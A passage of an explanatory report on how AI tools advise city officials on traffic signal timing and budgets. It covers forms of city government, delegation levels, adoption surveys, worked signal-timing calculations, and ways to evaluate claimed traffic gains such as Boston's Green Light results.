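# AI advice to mayors on traffic and city budgets: how it is made, checked and kept under democratic control

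## Who decides in a city, and where AI advice enters

City governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to propose traffic signal timings, forecast tax revenue, search past spending for savings and draft budget documents. Most of this work produces advice in the form of a number, a list or a text. The advice goes to an engineer or a budget analyst, who often edits it before passing it to the mayor. How much it matters depends partly on what the mayor has the power to decide, which varies by city.

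### Mayors, managers and councils

Two forms of city government are common in the United States. In a mayor-council city, voters elect a mayor who runs the administration and usually proposes the budget. In a council-manager city, the elected council hires a professional city manager, who runs the departments and draws up the budget, while the mayor leads the council and has little executive power. In both, the budget takes effect only if the council adopts it.

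Jacksonville, Florida, has the first arrangement. The mayor sends a proposed budget to the council in July, according to Resident News' *Deegan's State of Jax Initiative Faces Pushback from Finance Committee*. A seven-member finance committee holds hearings and can amend it. The full 19-member council then holds at least two public hearings and must approve a final version before 1 October, when the new fiscal year starts.

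Council members can use the committee stage to oppose the mayor's spending requests. In August 2025 Mayor Donna Deegan launched State of Jax, a website of statistics on the city's economy, health and schools, and the committee soon voted to strike the $237,300 she had requested for it. One member called the site redundant because a local nonprofit centre already ran a similar one. The chair objected that the mayor's office had built it before the council had agreed to pay. Deegan answered that the cuts were only recommendations to the full council. State of Jax is a data dashboard, not an AI system, but the council could remove funding for an AI adviser from the budget in the same way.

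In Dallas, the city manager drafts the budget. CBS News, in *Mayor Johnson says Dallas doesn't "have a revenue problem"*, reported that the manager, Kimberly Bizor Tolbert, released a proposed 2026-27 budget with $2.04 billion in the general fund (the account that pays for most ordinary services) and nearly 300 fewer positions. A day earlier, Mayor Eric Johnson had argued that AI would let the city work with fewer employees. In procurement, for example, he said software could read the many documents that bidders submit and people would check the work. Johnson can argue for this in public and vote on the budget as a member of the council, but he does not write the first draft. A budget tool in Dallas would therefore advise the manager's staff first and the elected officials indirectly, while in Jacksonville it could advise the mayor's own office.

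### Which decisions are political

City budgets separate operating spending from capital spending. Operating spending covers the year's running costs, such as salaries, fuel, software licences and park mowing. Capital spending buys things that last, such as a fire station or a bridge, and cities often borrow for it and repay over decades. New traffic signals are a capital purchase, but paying the technicians who maintain them is an operating cost every year afterwards. Advice based on only one of the two budgets can make a project seem cheaper than it is.

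Routine engineering decisions also differ from political ones, though the line is less clear. A traffic engineer can start one green light four seconds later, so that cars from the previous junction arrive on green, without a vote and usually without complaints. Taking green time from a main road to give pedestrians a longer crossing is a political decision, because it makes some residents wait so that others don't have to. In finance, estimating next year's interest payments is technical work, but giving nearly all of a budget's growth to police and fire services, as the Dallas proposal does, is a political choice about the city's priorities.

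The software's output does not separate routine adjustments from political choices, which makes oversight harder. In a list of new signal timings, for example, nothing marks the rows that move waiting time from one neighbourhood to another. Someone has to go through the list to find them.

### The basic terms

An *advisory output* is a forecast, ranking, timing plan or draft text that a system produces for a person who may accept, change or reject it. A predicted sales-tax total is one, if the budget director can lower it before it goes to the mayor. (A *timing plan* is the settings of a traffic signal: the length of its full cycle, the share of green for each direction, and the offset from the next signal.)

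An *objective* is the quantity a system is set to make as large or small as possible. For traffic signals in a city centre, it might be total vehicle *delay*, the extra travel time at junctions compared with passing through them unhindered. A *constraint* is a limit the system may not break. For example, the signal software may not cut a pedestrian crossing below its minimum time, however much drivers would gain. A *weight* is a number that sets how much one goal counts against another when a system combines several in one score. A city that wants faster buses might count a minute of a bus passenger's delay as two minutes of a driver's.

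A *large language model* (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a system that answers questions and drafts documents after being trained on large amounts of text. A mayor's aide might give an LLM a 400-page budget and ask for two pages on what has changed since last year.

Advice has *hidden influence* when it affects a decision in a way the decision maker does not know about but would want to. For example, a mayor might pick the first of five possible savings because she assumes the list runs from least to most harmful, when the software actually sorted it by how quickly the city could carry out each one.

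### Three degrees of delegation

A city can delegate more or less of a decision to an AI system. At the lowest level, the system shows current conditions or how they may develop, and a person decides what to do. At the next level, it recommends a specific action, and nothing changes until a person approves. At the highest level, it acts unless the person monitoring it intervenes.

| Degree | What the person does | Traffic signals | City budget |
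|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Reads and draws conclusions | A map of delay at each junction | A revenue forecast, or a search of past overtime spending |
| Recommends | Approves, changes or rejects | A new timing plan for one street | A ranked list of possible cuts, or draft budget text |
| Acts unless stopped | Watches and can intervene | Adaptive signal control | Rare: at most, software that blocks a purchase order when a department has used up its allotment |

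Signal tools span the whole scale. Boston's programme recommends timing changes, and city engineers choose whether to enter them. *Adaptive signal control*, which changes signal timing continually in response to measured traffic, acts unless stopped. It could hardly work otherwise, since a signal cycle lasts a minute or two and no engineer can approve each one. Human control therefore comes earlier, when somebody chooses the objective, the constraints and the weights.

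Budget tools, including those of San José and Jacksonville, stay on the two lower degrees because the law requires a vote to adopt a budget, which is a firmer barrier than any software setting. Tools on the lower degrees can still do harm. Where a city must balance its budget, a revenue forecast that is $10 million lower forces the city to find $10 million in cuts, taxes or reserves, so the forecast has much of the effect of a recommendation even though it formally only informs.

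Local officials seem to care about these differences. In *What Municipalities Really Want*, Croce and Siddiki surveyed 52 municipal leaders in New York State, many from rural towns and villages, and found them moderately comfortable with AI that provides information but far less comfortable with AI used in making decisions. The usual reassurance is that there is a "human in the loop". The U.S. Conference of Mayors' *Mayors AI Playbook* (2026), produced with Google, uses the phrase for a person who validates the system's suggestions and handles difficult exceptions, such as an employee who reads an AI-drafted reply to a resident before sending it. In this sense of the phrase, the system only recommends. Vendors and officials also use it more loosely for someone who only has the power to switch a system off, so a councillor who hears it should ask whether the system can act before that person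 approves.

### How many cities use AI, and for what

Surveys give very different answers, largely because some ask about interest and others about use. One figure still in circulation is that 96 percent of mayors are interested in AI. Jordan (2026), in *How NLC's AI & Emerging Tech Forum Is Advancing Responsible AI*, repeated it in May 2026 on the website of the National League of Cities, and the Florida television station WSFL has repeated it too. The figure almost certainly comes from 2023 research and seems to have been misattributed to mayors since then. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Mayors are interested in generative AI, but adoption rates remain low* reports that 96 percent of city staff expressed interest, compared with 78 percent of the 80 mayors surveyed. The mayors' survey was already in the news when Axios' *Mayors test out AI tools in city government* (2023) appeared that October.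 In the same research, Bloomberg Philanthropies found that only one of 53 cities, or 2 percent, was implementing generative AI (systems that produce text or images, including LLMs) at the time.

The most useful count of AI use in traffic and budget work is *Artificial Intelligence in Local Government* (2024), a survey by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA), the professional body of city managers. In April and May 2024, 635 American local governments responded, mostly through their chief administrators. Of these, 4.4 percent reported using AI in transportation and 12.6 percent in local policy work, a category that includes budget modelling. Just over half reported none of the listed uses. When asked separately where AI had the most potential, with up to three answers allowed, 17.8 percent chose transportation and 37.6 percent chose policy work. Quoting these last two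 figures as adoption rates would overstate use three- or fourfold.

The ICMA figures are more than two years old, and four in ten respondents came from places with 5,000 to 25,000 residents. Many of these places have few signals to manage, so the share of governments using AI for traffic is a poor guide to the share of Americans who drive through signals that use AI. Euna Solutions' *State of Public Budgeting 2026 Report* (2026) is more recent but covers only budgets. Half of its respondents reported no current use of AI in budgeting. Among the larger finance teams, 59 percent used generative tools, compared with 17 percent of teams of three or fewer. However, only 46 people answered, and Euna sells budgeting software.

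English councils report much higher AI use, but in answer to a looser question. In the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), 95 percent of responding councils were "using or exploring" AI, and half of all respondents placed themselves at the beginning. The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain* gives separate figures for the same survey. It reports that 11 percent of the councils used no AI, though about half of these were exploring it, and the other 89 percent had at least some use. A year earlier, 19 percent used none. Only a third of councils replied, and the association warns against treating the results as representative of all councils.

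Local government staff use AI mostly for office work. *AI Reached Local Governments Before Policy Did* (Silva, Schwanke and Ruff, 2026) reports that two-thirds of a self-selected group of 35 mostly senior staff in small Pennsylvania municipalities used generative AI at least monthly, chiefly for writing, summaries and meeting notes. LPIP Hub's *AI in Local Government*, a review of 101 published case studies from the United Kingdom, found LLMs used for much the same tasks, along with transcription and translation. Some uses are more specialised. Tucson's water department, for example, uses AI to predict which pipes will fail, WSFL reported.

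AI probably reaches a mayor's papers most often through an employee using a chatbot to finish a memo, rather than through a purpose-built budget or traffic system. MissionSquare Research Institute, which studies the public-sector workforce, surveyed 2,000 American state and local government employees and found that 46 percent used AI tools in their work, 17 percent daily. In an ICMA interview, *AI Is Already in the Local Government Workplace*, the institute's researcher Gerald Young added that more than half said the use was their own team's preference, while about a third said their employers had told them to use it. He also reported that 28 percent said nobody, or hardly anybody, reviewed the results, which in practice brings a system that recommends close to one that acts.

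### What counts as hidden influence

Hidden influence can come from a deliberate scheme, but it can also arise without anyone intending it, for example from a default setting that no one has looked at since installation. It differs from several similar things because the mayor does not know about the effect and would want to know.

Persuasion is easiest to recognize when it is open. If an LLM drafts a memo titled "The case for closing the Elm Street library", the mayor knows that she is reading one side and can ask for the other. Persuasion is harder to recognize in a comparison. State of Jax is to include annual reports that compare Jacksonville with peer cities, and a person or a program has to choose the peers. Jacksonville would look prosperous beside poorer cities and neglected beside richer ones. If the list of peers is on the first page, the persuasion is open and a council member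 can dispute the choice, but almost no reader will look for the list in an appendix, even though all of them could. It seems right to judge openness by what a busy reader would notice, so a list in an appendix counts as hidden.

Read literally, the definition of hidden influence also covers plain error. A mayor does not know that a forecast has counted a federal grant twice, and she would want to. But such errors have no consistent direction and end once somebody corrects them, while hidden influence pushes decisions the same way each time. A revenue forecast that comes in 2 percent low every year is a borderline case. Finance officers have reason to guess low, since a surplus causes less trouble than a shortfall, and a model built on their past forecasts could also forecast low. This is a policy of caution if the mayor knows about the margin. Otherwise, she turns down programmes the city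 could have afforded, and each year's miss looks like chance.

Staff have always influenced the mayor's decisions too. A budget director who brings the mayor three options has already dropped many others. The mayor expects this, and because he knows the director, he can often guess which way she leans and can ask what she left out. But if she asked an LLM for the options, tidied the wording and sent them up under her own name, the mayor will allow for her leanings and not for the model's, because he doesn't know a model was involved. In the ICMA interview, Young raises a similar worry, that a report could reach the city council without proper review by either the city manager or the department head. The problem is less serious if the director threw out half the options and checked the figures in the rest, because the advice is then hers and she can answer for it. If she only changed the heading,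 she has passed on leanings that neither she nor the mayor knows about.

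## Setting the goal of a traffic system and computing the signal timings

### Cycle, green share and offset

A signal's cycle is the time it takes to serve every direction once. In a 90-second cycle, about ten seconds might be lost to yellow lights, periods when every direction has a red light, and drivers who are slow to start. That leaves about 80 seconds of usable green to divide among the roads. A longer cycle wastes less time overall because the signal changes less often, but anyone who arrives on red waits longer, including pedestrians.

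Engineers coordinate neighbouring signals by setting the offset, which is the delay between the start of green at one junction and the start of green at the next. If two junctions are 300 metres apart, cars travelling at 50 kilometres an hour take about 22 seconds to get from one to the other, so the second green should start about 22 seconds after the first. Drivers going the other way may then meet a red light. Engineers usually set the offset to suit the busier direction, which in the morning is often towards the city centre.

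Computing these settings is mostly arithmetic once somebody has chosen the objective. The choice of objective can change which settings are best, even at a single junction with ordinary traffic.

### One junction, two best timings

Suppose 900 cars an hour use a main road, with 1.2 people in each. The side street carries 280 cars with the same occupancy and 20 buses with 40 people each. It has a quarter of the vehicles but slightly more than half of the people, 1,136 an hour against 1,080. While the light is green, the queue on each approach drives off at 1,800 vehicles an hour, which engineers call the saturation flow. The cycle is 90 seconds, with 80 seconds of usable green. The side street must get at least 18 seconds of green because pedestrians cross the main road during that time.

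Engineers often estimate waiting times with a formula that the British researcher F. V. Webster published in 1958. Its first term, the uniform delay, assumes that vehicles arrive at an even rate and that each queue clears before the green ends:

average delay per vehicle = (C − g)² / (2C × (1 − q/s))

Here C is the cycle length, g the green time, q the arriving flow and s the saturation flow. The time without green, C − g, is squared because a longer wait stops more vehicles and delays each of them longer.

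Let g now stand for the side street's green. The main road gets the remaining 80 − g seconds, so it goes without green for 10 + g seconds. Its ratio q/s is 900/1,800, or one half, and the side street's is 300/1,800, or one sixth. Putting these into the formula gives:

main road delay = (10 + g)² / 90

side street delay = (90 − g)² / 150

To minimise vehicle delay, multiply each expression by the number of vehicles an hour and add the results:

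900 × (10 + g)² / 90 + 300 × (90 − g)² / 150 = 10(10 + g)² + 2(90 − g)²

This total is smallest when 20(10 + g) = 4(90 − g), which gives g = 6.7 seconds. That is below the permitted minimum and too short to clear the side street's traffic, which needs 15 seconds a cycle. The total rises as g increases above 6.7 seconds, so the best permitted value is the minimum, 18 seconds.

To minimise person delay, multiply by people instead of vehicles:

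1,080 × (10 + g)² / 90 + 1,136 × (90 − g)² / 150 = 12(10 + g)² + 7.57(90 − g)²

This is smallest where 24(10 + g) = 15.15(90 − g), at g = 28.7, or about 29 seconds.

| | Side green 18 s | Side green 29 s |
|---|---|---|
| Main road green | 62 s | 51 s |
| Average delay on the main road | 8.7 s | 16.9 s |
| Average delay on the side street | 34.6 s | 24.8 s |
| Total vehicle delay in an hour | 5.1 vehicle-hours | 6.3 vehicle-hours |
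| Total person delay in an hour | 13.5 person-hours | 12.9 person-hours |
| Vehicles that stop in an hour | 848 | 1,024 |

Each timing is correct for the goal it was computed to meet. The longer green for the side street adds about eight seconds to each main-road driver's wait and shortens each side-street traveller's by about ten. It cuts total person delay by only 5 percent but raises vehicle delay by 24 percent, so a councillor could reasonably prefer either plan.

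A city concerned with emissions might count stops instead, since cars burn extra fuel when they accelerate away. That goal also gives 18 seconds, even if one stopping bus counts as ten stopping cars. A city that put pedestrians first would probably lengthen the side green and shorten the cycle, which the example holds at 90 seconds.

Some inputs matter as much as the objective. If the buses carry 20 people instead of 40, minimising person delay gives the side street only 19 seconds. Someone who wants to keep the main road moving could therefore argue for counting vehicles, or could use a low estimate of bus ridership, which would attract less attention. The pedestrian minimum also matters. Under the vehicle objective, it alone sets the side street's 18 seconds, so if the city raised it to 22 seconds for slower walkers, the side street would get 22.

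The uniform-delay term ignores the irregular arrival of real vehicles. Webster's full formula accounts for this with a second term, x² / (2q(1 − x)), where x is demand as a share of the capacity that the green provides. Adding it moves the best side green to about 21 seconds to minimize vehicle delay and 25 to minimize person delay, which narrows the gap between the two from eleven seconds to four. The formula also omits platoons released by the previous signal, crashes, and pedestrians' waiting time. Because it uses total delay, it counts one person waiting 70 seconds the same as ten people waiting seven seconds each.

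### Fixed plans and adaptive systems

With fixed plans, engineers count traffic, compute timings in advance for different parts of the day and load them into the signal. The City of Toronto usually uses five plans: morning peak, afternoon peak, midday, night and weekend. A central computer switches each junction to a stored plan and checks that it is running. If the connection fails, the equipment on the street can keep the signals coordinated for about a day. An engineer approves every plan before it is used, so a councillor can ask to see the plan and find out who signed it. The drawback is that the plans don't adjust to changes in traffic until someone counts again.

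Actuated signals add detectors, usually under the road surface. When a car passes over one, a simple rule extends the green or ends it early. According to *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), this is the prevailing practice. Engineers approve the rule and its limits, and the detector readings then determine the length of each green within those limits.

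Adaptive signals, which continually recalculate their own timings, are still uncommon in the United States. In Scientific American's *Can Google Make Stoplights Smarter?*, University of Pittsburgh engineer Aleksandar Stevanovic put their share of American signals at 4 to 5 percent. The article gives cost as one reason they are not more common.

The best-known adaptive systems are SCOOT, developed in Britain, and SCATS, developed in Sydney. Both gather detector data from across a network, adjust the coordinated timings and send the new settings to the junctions (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms*). SCOOT predicts queues and changes the timings in small steps to reduce a weighted total of delay and stops. SCATS is mainly designed to balance how fully traffic uses the green time on competing approaches. Neither goal accounts for how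 many people each vehicle carries, so a full bus gets no priority unless the city adds it.

Nobody approves the individual timing changes in such a system. In Toronto, the main opportunity to influence them came in 2017, when the city reviewed what should replace SCOOT. It had used SCOOT since 1992 and extended it to about 400 junctions. The review considered support for public transport priority and road-safety goals, as well as maintenance and cost. Toronto chose SCATS after a pilot and had installed it at roughly 185 signals by 2025. A councillor who wanted buses to wait less at those signals would have had more effect during the review than by complaining about one junction afterwards.

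London is trying to widen the objective of its signal system. Transport for London's *TfL and Yunex successfully complete world leading upgrade to London's traffic signal* (2024) announced a new platform for the capital's signals that can run FUSION, a successor to SCOOT. FUSION is meant to divide green time among pedestrians, cyclists, buses and cars. This requires a weight for each group, or a rule with the same effect. The announcement gives no weights, and a London Assembly member should ask for them.

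### Junctions that work out their own timings

Surtrac, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University first ran at nine junctions in Pittsburgh in 2012, has no central computer that sets the timings. Each junction has its own small computer in the roadside cabinet. Smith, Barlow and colleagues (2013), in *SURTRAC*, describe the procedure:

1. Cameras or other detectors report the vehicles that are waiting and those on their way.
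2. The software groups them into clusters. A standing queue is one cluster, and a platoon arriving together is another.
3. It looks for the order of serving the clusters that gives the least total delay, much as a workshop would schedule jobs on a single machine. To save time, it compares partial schedules that have served the same clusters and end on the same green, and keeps only the one with the least delay.
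4. It sends each neighbouring junction a forecast of the vehicles it is about to release. The neighbour adds them to the traffic its own detectors report and plans further ahead.

In the Pittsburgh pilot, the computers forecast traffic two minutes ahead and could repeat the procedure as often as once a second. The forecasts assume that neighbouring junctions will keep to their schedules, which they sometimes don't. Short blocks cause particular trouble because a queue can fill the street and block the junction behind it. Surtrac has a separate mechanism that changes the lights early when it detects this risk.

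The scheduler decides each green without anyone's approval, but the ordinary signal controller still enforces the minimum and maximum times and safe transitions that engineers have set. The published design minimises total vehicle delay, so in the worked example Surtrac would give the side street no extra priority for its bus passengers. Xie, Smith and colleagues, who developed Surtrac, wrote in *Coping with real world challenges in real time urban traffic control* (2014) that optimising vehicle flows must also take buses and pedestrians into account. The US Department of Transportation's *Surtrac for the People* (2018) described a project to add pedestrian-friendly features in Pittsburgh, where the system had by then spread to 50 junctions. Signal research has generally followed the same order, starting with cars and adding other road users later.

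Max-pressure control is simpler. It began as a method for routing data through radio networks, and traffic researchers adapted it about twenty years later. In the basic version, the controller takes three steps at fixed intervals:

1. For each movement through the junction, such as straight ahead from the north, it takes the number of vehicles waiting and subtracts the queues on the road they would enter. Each of those queues counts in proportion to the share of drivers expected to join it.
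2. For each possible green, it multiplies these differences by the saturation flows and adds them up. The sum is the pressure.
3. It gives green to the combination with the highest pressure.

Suppose 12 cars are waiting on one road. At the next junction, 70 percent of them will go straight on, joining a queue of ten cars, and 30 percent will turn left, joining a queue of five. The difference between the number waiting and the weighted average of the queues downstream is 12 − (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5), or 3.5. On the cross street, eight cars are waiting and the single queue downstream has two, so the difference is 6. If the saturation flows are equal, the cross street gets the green even though fewer cars are waiting there, because the queue downstream is much shorter.

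Researchers like max-pressure because it is proven to keep queues from growing without limit if any way of running the signals could. Each junction needs to know only its own queues and those next to it. The proof assumes that a road can hold any number of cars, that every turn has its own lane and that the share of drivers making each turn stays constant, but city streets break all of these assumptions. Al Asif and colleagues found that most versions of the method had been tried only in simulation.

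Their review also shows how political choices become parameters. One version multiplies a movement's pressure by the average number of people in its vehicles, which favours a street with full buses. Another forces a pedestrian green once people have waited longer than a set limit. A third includes pedestrians in the pressure directly, but multiplies their contribution by a number between 0 and 1, because so many people can cross at once that pedestrians would otherwise get the green too often. A fourth, for bicycles and other non-motor vehicles, uses a conversion factor of 0.22 but leaves cyclists out of the calculation when the queues of motor vehicles pass 85 percent of a set measure.

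There may be good engineering reasons for that last rule, since overflowing queues can block other junctions. But a council asked in plain words to vote that cyclists should no longer count when traffic is heavy would certainly want a debate. A max-pressure system gives green lights without further approval, so the people who choose these numbers approve its decisions in advance, whether or not they think of it that way.

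### Controllers that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program learns a rule for choosing the next green light by trying many timings in a simulator, instead of following a rule that engineers wrote. The *state* is the information the program receives, such as the number of cars in each lane and which light is green. The *action* is what it may do, such as keep the current green or switch to another. After each action it receives a *reward*, a number that might be higher when the queues are shorter. Over many simulated hours, the program adjusts its choices to collect more reward.

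An RL system's objective is its reward, and choosing a good one is hard even when everyone agrees on what they want. *Assessment of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Modal Urban Traffic Control* (2020) compared 30 rewards based on queues, waiting time, delay, average speed or the number of road users served. It tested them in a simulation of a real junction in Greater Manchester with vehicles and pedestrians. Rewards for higher speed gave the lowest waiting times for vehicles and pedestrians together, and rewards for shorter queues did almost as well. So the interests of drivers and pedestrians don't always conflict, and a city that picks a poor reward could make both groups wait longer. The study covered only one junction, though, and some people can wait a long time even when their group's average wait is short.

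A learned controller can also do worse on the street than in the simulator. *Sim2Signal* (Al Rafi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) tested four parts of this problem by moving trained controllers into a second simulator that stood in for the real world. The tests changed what the detectors reported, how quickly the signal obeyed, how drivers behaved, and which goal counted. Performance fell in all four cases, and fell most when signals were slow to respond. Real signals often count down before they change, so if a controller was trained without the countdown, the queue it is responding to will have changed by the time the light turns green.

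The mismatch in goals is the most relevant one for elected officials. Al Rafi and colleagues trained controllers on the usual traffic measures, then scored them on objectives that gave more weight to efficiency, emissions, safety or fairness. Agencies care about all of these, but simulators provide figures for only some of them. A city might therefore buy a controller trained to shorten queues and assume it also serves the city's safety policy. The tests covered only vehicles, with no pedestrians on the simulated streets.

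Engineers can choose the reward, set hard limits and decide whether to switch the controller on, but after that it picks each green light itself. They can't read its timings in advance as they would with a fixed plan, because the learned rule is usually stored in the many numbers of a neural network. They have to test how it behaves instead, and the tests can miss problems in situations nobody thought to try.

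### Green Light's proposals to city engineers

Google's Green Light only recommends signal timings, and an engineer decides whether to apply them. It needs no new equipment at the junction because it relies on the movements of phones and cars that use Google Maps. Boston, discussed in the previous section, joined in 2024.

Google Research's *Green Light* describes a service that infers how a signal is currently running, including its cycle, green shares and coordination with nearby signals, from where and when vehicles stop and start. It then models typical traffic through the day and looks for changes that would help. *How Google uses AI to reduce stop-and-go traffic on your route* (Marini, 2024) gives the examples of taking several seconds off a red light outside the rush hour and coordinating two junctions that run independently. City engineers see each proposal and the supporting traffic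 patterns on a dashboard, then accept or reject it. If they accept, they enter the new timing with the city's own tools, and Google reports on the effect two weeks later.

Seattle Department of Transportation's *We're reducing emissions by optimizing signal timing in partnership with Google* explains that the department's staff review proposed timing changes, monitor the results and reverse a change if necessary. They reversed at least one recommended change, which a department spokesperson told Scientific American had produced no net benefit.

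The approval matters because Green Light's objective is narrow. At the time of that article, it optimised only the number of stops by personal vehicles. Google had picked test junctions without complications such as bus lanes, bike lanes, trolleys and busy pedestrian crossings. At such junctions the objective is fairly uncontroversial, since few people benefit from unnecessary stops. Elsewhere it can conflict with the city's own policy. At the junction in the worked example, minimising vehicle stops gives the street with the buses only its minimum green time.

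Transport for Greater Manchester, the public body that runs the area's signals, told Scientific American that its engineers often ignored Google's recommendations. In many places, they had deliberately timed the lights to give buses priority or keep commuters out of residential streets. Such signals can look badly timed because the software can infer from Maps data that drivers are stopping more than they need to, but the data don't show that the timing was deliberate.

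The same organisation's analysis manager, David Atkin, also praises the service on Google Research's page, crediting Green Light with pointing engineers to opportunities they had been unable to see in a network of 2,400 signals. The two statements are compatible, because a list of junctions where cars stop a lot is useful to a small team even if the team rejects many of the proposed timings. But the team needs engineers who know why each signal runs as it does. If the person who set up the bus priority has retired and left no note, her successor may accept the proposal and cancel a policy without knowing it existed.

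Google presents fewer stops as a way to lower emissions, which is a further assumption. Google Research calculates the climate benefit as if all traffic consisted of one type of vehicle, so a bus counts the same as a small car in its estimate. Smoother driving may also encourage people to drive more. Stevanovic warned in Scientific American that this becomes more likely the more a city favours cars over public transport, cycling and walking. A mayor who wants to lower emissions across the city should therefore treat fewer stops at a junction as an indirect measure of progress.

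### Simulating road closures and speed limits

Cities also use traffic models for decisions beyond signal timing, such as whether to close a street to cars or lower a speed limit. Planners choose which options to simulate, and the results go to officials or the council, who decide what to build or change.

*AI Optimisation for Corridor Performance* (Sarvi, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) describes one such model, a digital twin (a detailed computer copy) of a Melbourne road network with 28 signalled junctions, developed with the company Cubic Transportation Systems. The team converted traffic volumes from the city's SCATS detectors into trips between starting points and destinations. Simulated drivers then chose routes, and the program repeated this step while gradually adding traffic until the pattern settled. The team ran 36 scenarios with changes to signals, speed limits and road closures,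 and compared traffic volume and average speed with a baseline. A separate AI model, trained on real Melbourne data, forecast speeds and volumes up to an hour ahead.

Drivers' choice of routes matters most when modelling a street closure. A model that kept everyone on their old routes would predict an unrealistic jam at the barrier. The Melbourne team therefore recalculated the routes after large changes, such as raising a speed limit from 50 to 80 kilometres an hour.

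It also made simplifications that are sensible for testing signals but would be risky in a debate about a closure. To keep the model manageable, it left out very minor roads and ruled out long detours. Residents near a proposed closure usually worry about drivers cutting through small streets, but the model can't show extra traffic on roads it leaves out. The model also covers only vehicles, and the scenario results are volumes and speeds. Those figures alone would show a council how much a lower speed limit slows drivers, but not the injuries it might prevent, which are usually the reason for proposing it.

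## Checking whether the traffic gains are real

Once a city has changed its signal timings, it can measure delay on the street, which is better evidence than any model's forecast. But delay also depends on the weather, the school calendar, roadworks and fuel prices. To credit a fall in delay to the new timings, evaluators have to estimate what the delay would have been without them. Published evaluations differ greatly in how carefully they do this.

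### What would have happened anyway

In the simplest design, engineers measure delay for a few weeks, change the signal timings and measure again. This before-and-after comparison is cheap, but it can't separate the effect of the new timings from the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime. Toronto had an extreme case in 2020. In the two months after pandemic restrictions began, travel times across the city improved by 37 percent in the morning peak and 44 percent in the evening, according to the City of Toronto's *MoveTO 2021-25* (2020), a staff report on managing congestion. A signal system switched on that March would have appeared to cut travel times sharply even if it had no effect.

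A comparison corridor, a similar street that keeps its old timings, helps correct for this. Suppose average delay falls from 50 seconds to 42 on the retimed street, or by 16 percent, and from 50 to 47 on the comparison street over the same weeks. The better estimate of the effect of retiming is 8 − 3 = 5 seconds, or 10 percent. The two streets should be far enough apart that drivers don't switch from one to the other, since that would change the delay on both.

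Engineers can also test adaptive control by switching it off and on again. If they choose at random which weeks it runs, storms and holidays will tend to affect the weeks with and without it equally. Switching only once gives weaker evidence because it is just another before-and-after comparison.

The measurements should cover every approach, including the side streets, because green time given to one road often comes from another. Phone data are a convenient way to measure drivers' delays, but somebody usually has to measure pedestrians' waits separately, with cameras or a stopwatch. It also helps if someone other than the supplier or the department that bought the system does the measuring. Even an honest evaluator has many hours, streets and measures to choose from, so the city should decide which to use before it changes the signal timings.

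### Why the worst junctions improve on their own

Cities tend to retime the junctions with the longest delays. This is a sensible use of engineers' time, but recorded delays can then fall even when traffic has not really improved.

Imagine 100 junctions that all have the same true average delay, 40 seconds. The figure measured in any one week varies by chance, with a standard deviation of 6 seconds, so about two-thirds of the readings fall between 34 and 46. An analyst ranks the junctions by last week's delay and picks the worst ten. In a normal distribution, the top tenth averages about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so these ten junctions will show a delay of roughly

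40 + 1.75 × 6 = 50.5 seconds

The city retimes them, and the new timings make no difference at all. The following week the ten junctions average about 40 seconds, because only chance had put them at the top of the list. The apparent gain is

(50.5 − 40) / 50.5 = 21 percent

Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Measuring for longer reduces it. Averaging over four weeks halves the random variation to 3 seconds, if the weeks are independent, and shrinks the false gain to about 12 percent. The false gain disappears if the analyst chooses the junctions from one month's data and takes the "before" reading from a different month. The city could also list the worst twenty junctions and retime ten of them, chosen at random. In this example, the retimed ten and the other ten would both improve by about 17 percent, so the city would know that the new timings had no effect.

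Real junctions differ in their true delay, and one that is bad every week won't recover by chance, so the false gain is usually smaller in practice than in the example. How much smaller depends on the data used to choose the junctions. Google Research says Green Light picks junctions by the expected impact of retiming them, which is different from picking those with the longest recent delay. If it bases that estimate on many weeks of driving, regression to the mean should matter little, but a city using the service should ask whether it does.

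### Boston's averages and reversals

Boston has published more about its results with Green Light than most cities. The City of Boston's *Mayor Wu Announces Expansion of Project Green Light Signal Optimization Program* reports that engineers had used Google's recommendations at 114 junctions, and that this cut unnecessary stops by "up to 33%" at certain congested ones. That figure is close to the best result, since it matches the reduction at Atlantic Avenue and Richmond Street, and one junction in Charlestown reached 34 percent.

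The averages are more useful. For the programme's second phase, the traffic analytics company INRIX found 13.5 percent less delay and 20 percent fewer unnecessary stops across the newly retimed junctions. INRIX worked for the city, so these numbers don't depend on Google's own impact reports. However, the announcement mentions no comparison junctions or measurement period, so it is hard to rule out regression to the mean or a quieter season.

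Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former Chief of Streets, gave a franker account in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light*. By then the city had applied recommendations at more than a quarter of its 900 signals. Delay had fallen by 13 percent on average at the modified junctions, but engineers had reversed the changes at about a third of locations because they had not helped or had made things worse.

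He doesn't say whether the 13 percent includes the reversed changes, and this could matter a great deal. Suppose the city retimes all 100 imaginary junctions, with no real effect, and measures delay at each for one week before and one week after. If it then reverses the worst-performing third and averages the rest, those junctions will show about 11 percent less delay through chance alone. Boston's gain probably didn't arise this way, since measurements over several weeks vary less and delay at some busy Back Bay junctions fell by 27 percent. Still, a city that wants to know how good the advice was should average the results of every change it tried, including those it reversed.

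The reversals also show why a follow-up check is worthwhile. *Systematic Data Driven Detection of Unintentional Changes in Traffic Light Plans* (Rottenstreich, Karliner and colleagues, 2024) studied real timing changes in ten cities with more than 9,900 junctions. It focused on changes to cycle length and found that many of them increased delay. A city that never measures delay after such changes would keep the harmful ones without knowing it had made traffic worse.

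Part of Boston's benefit came from repairs. Franklin-Hodge writes that some of the opportunities Google found were broken vehicle detectors or misconfigured signal plans. Drivers gain just as much from a repaired detector, but an ordinary inspection could have found the same fault.

Boston may have the data to show whether the AI adds anything to normal engineering work. In the fiscal year of the announcement, its Traffic Management Center also carried out 81 traditional retimings, but the announcement doesn't include their results. If those retimings also cut delay by 13 percent, Green Light's advantage would be saving staff time.

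### A corridor that got worse

The most detailed negative result comes from Champaign, Illinois. To find out whether adaptive control worked, the state's transport department chose a product called SynchroGreen for Neil Street, a main road near the university. *Evaluation of Adaptive Signal Control Technology* (Benekohal, Garshasebi and colleagues, 2019) compares five junctions under ordinary coordinated timings in February and March 2017 with the same junctions under adaptive control in April. By then, the supplier had had two years to tune the system.

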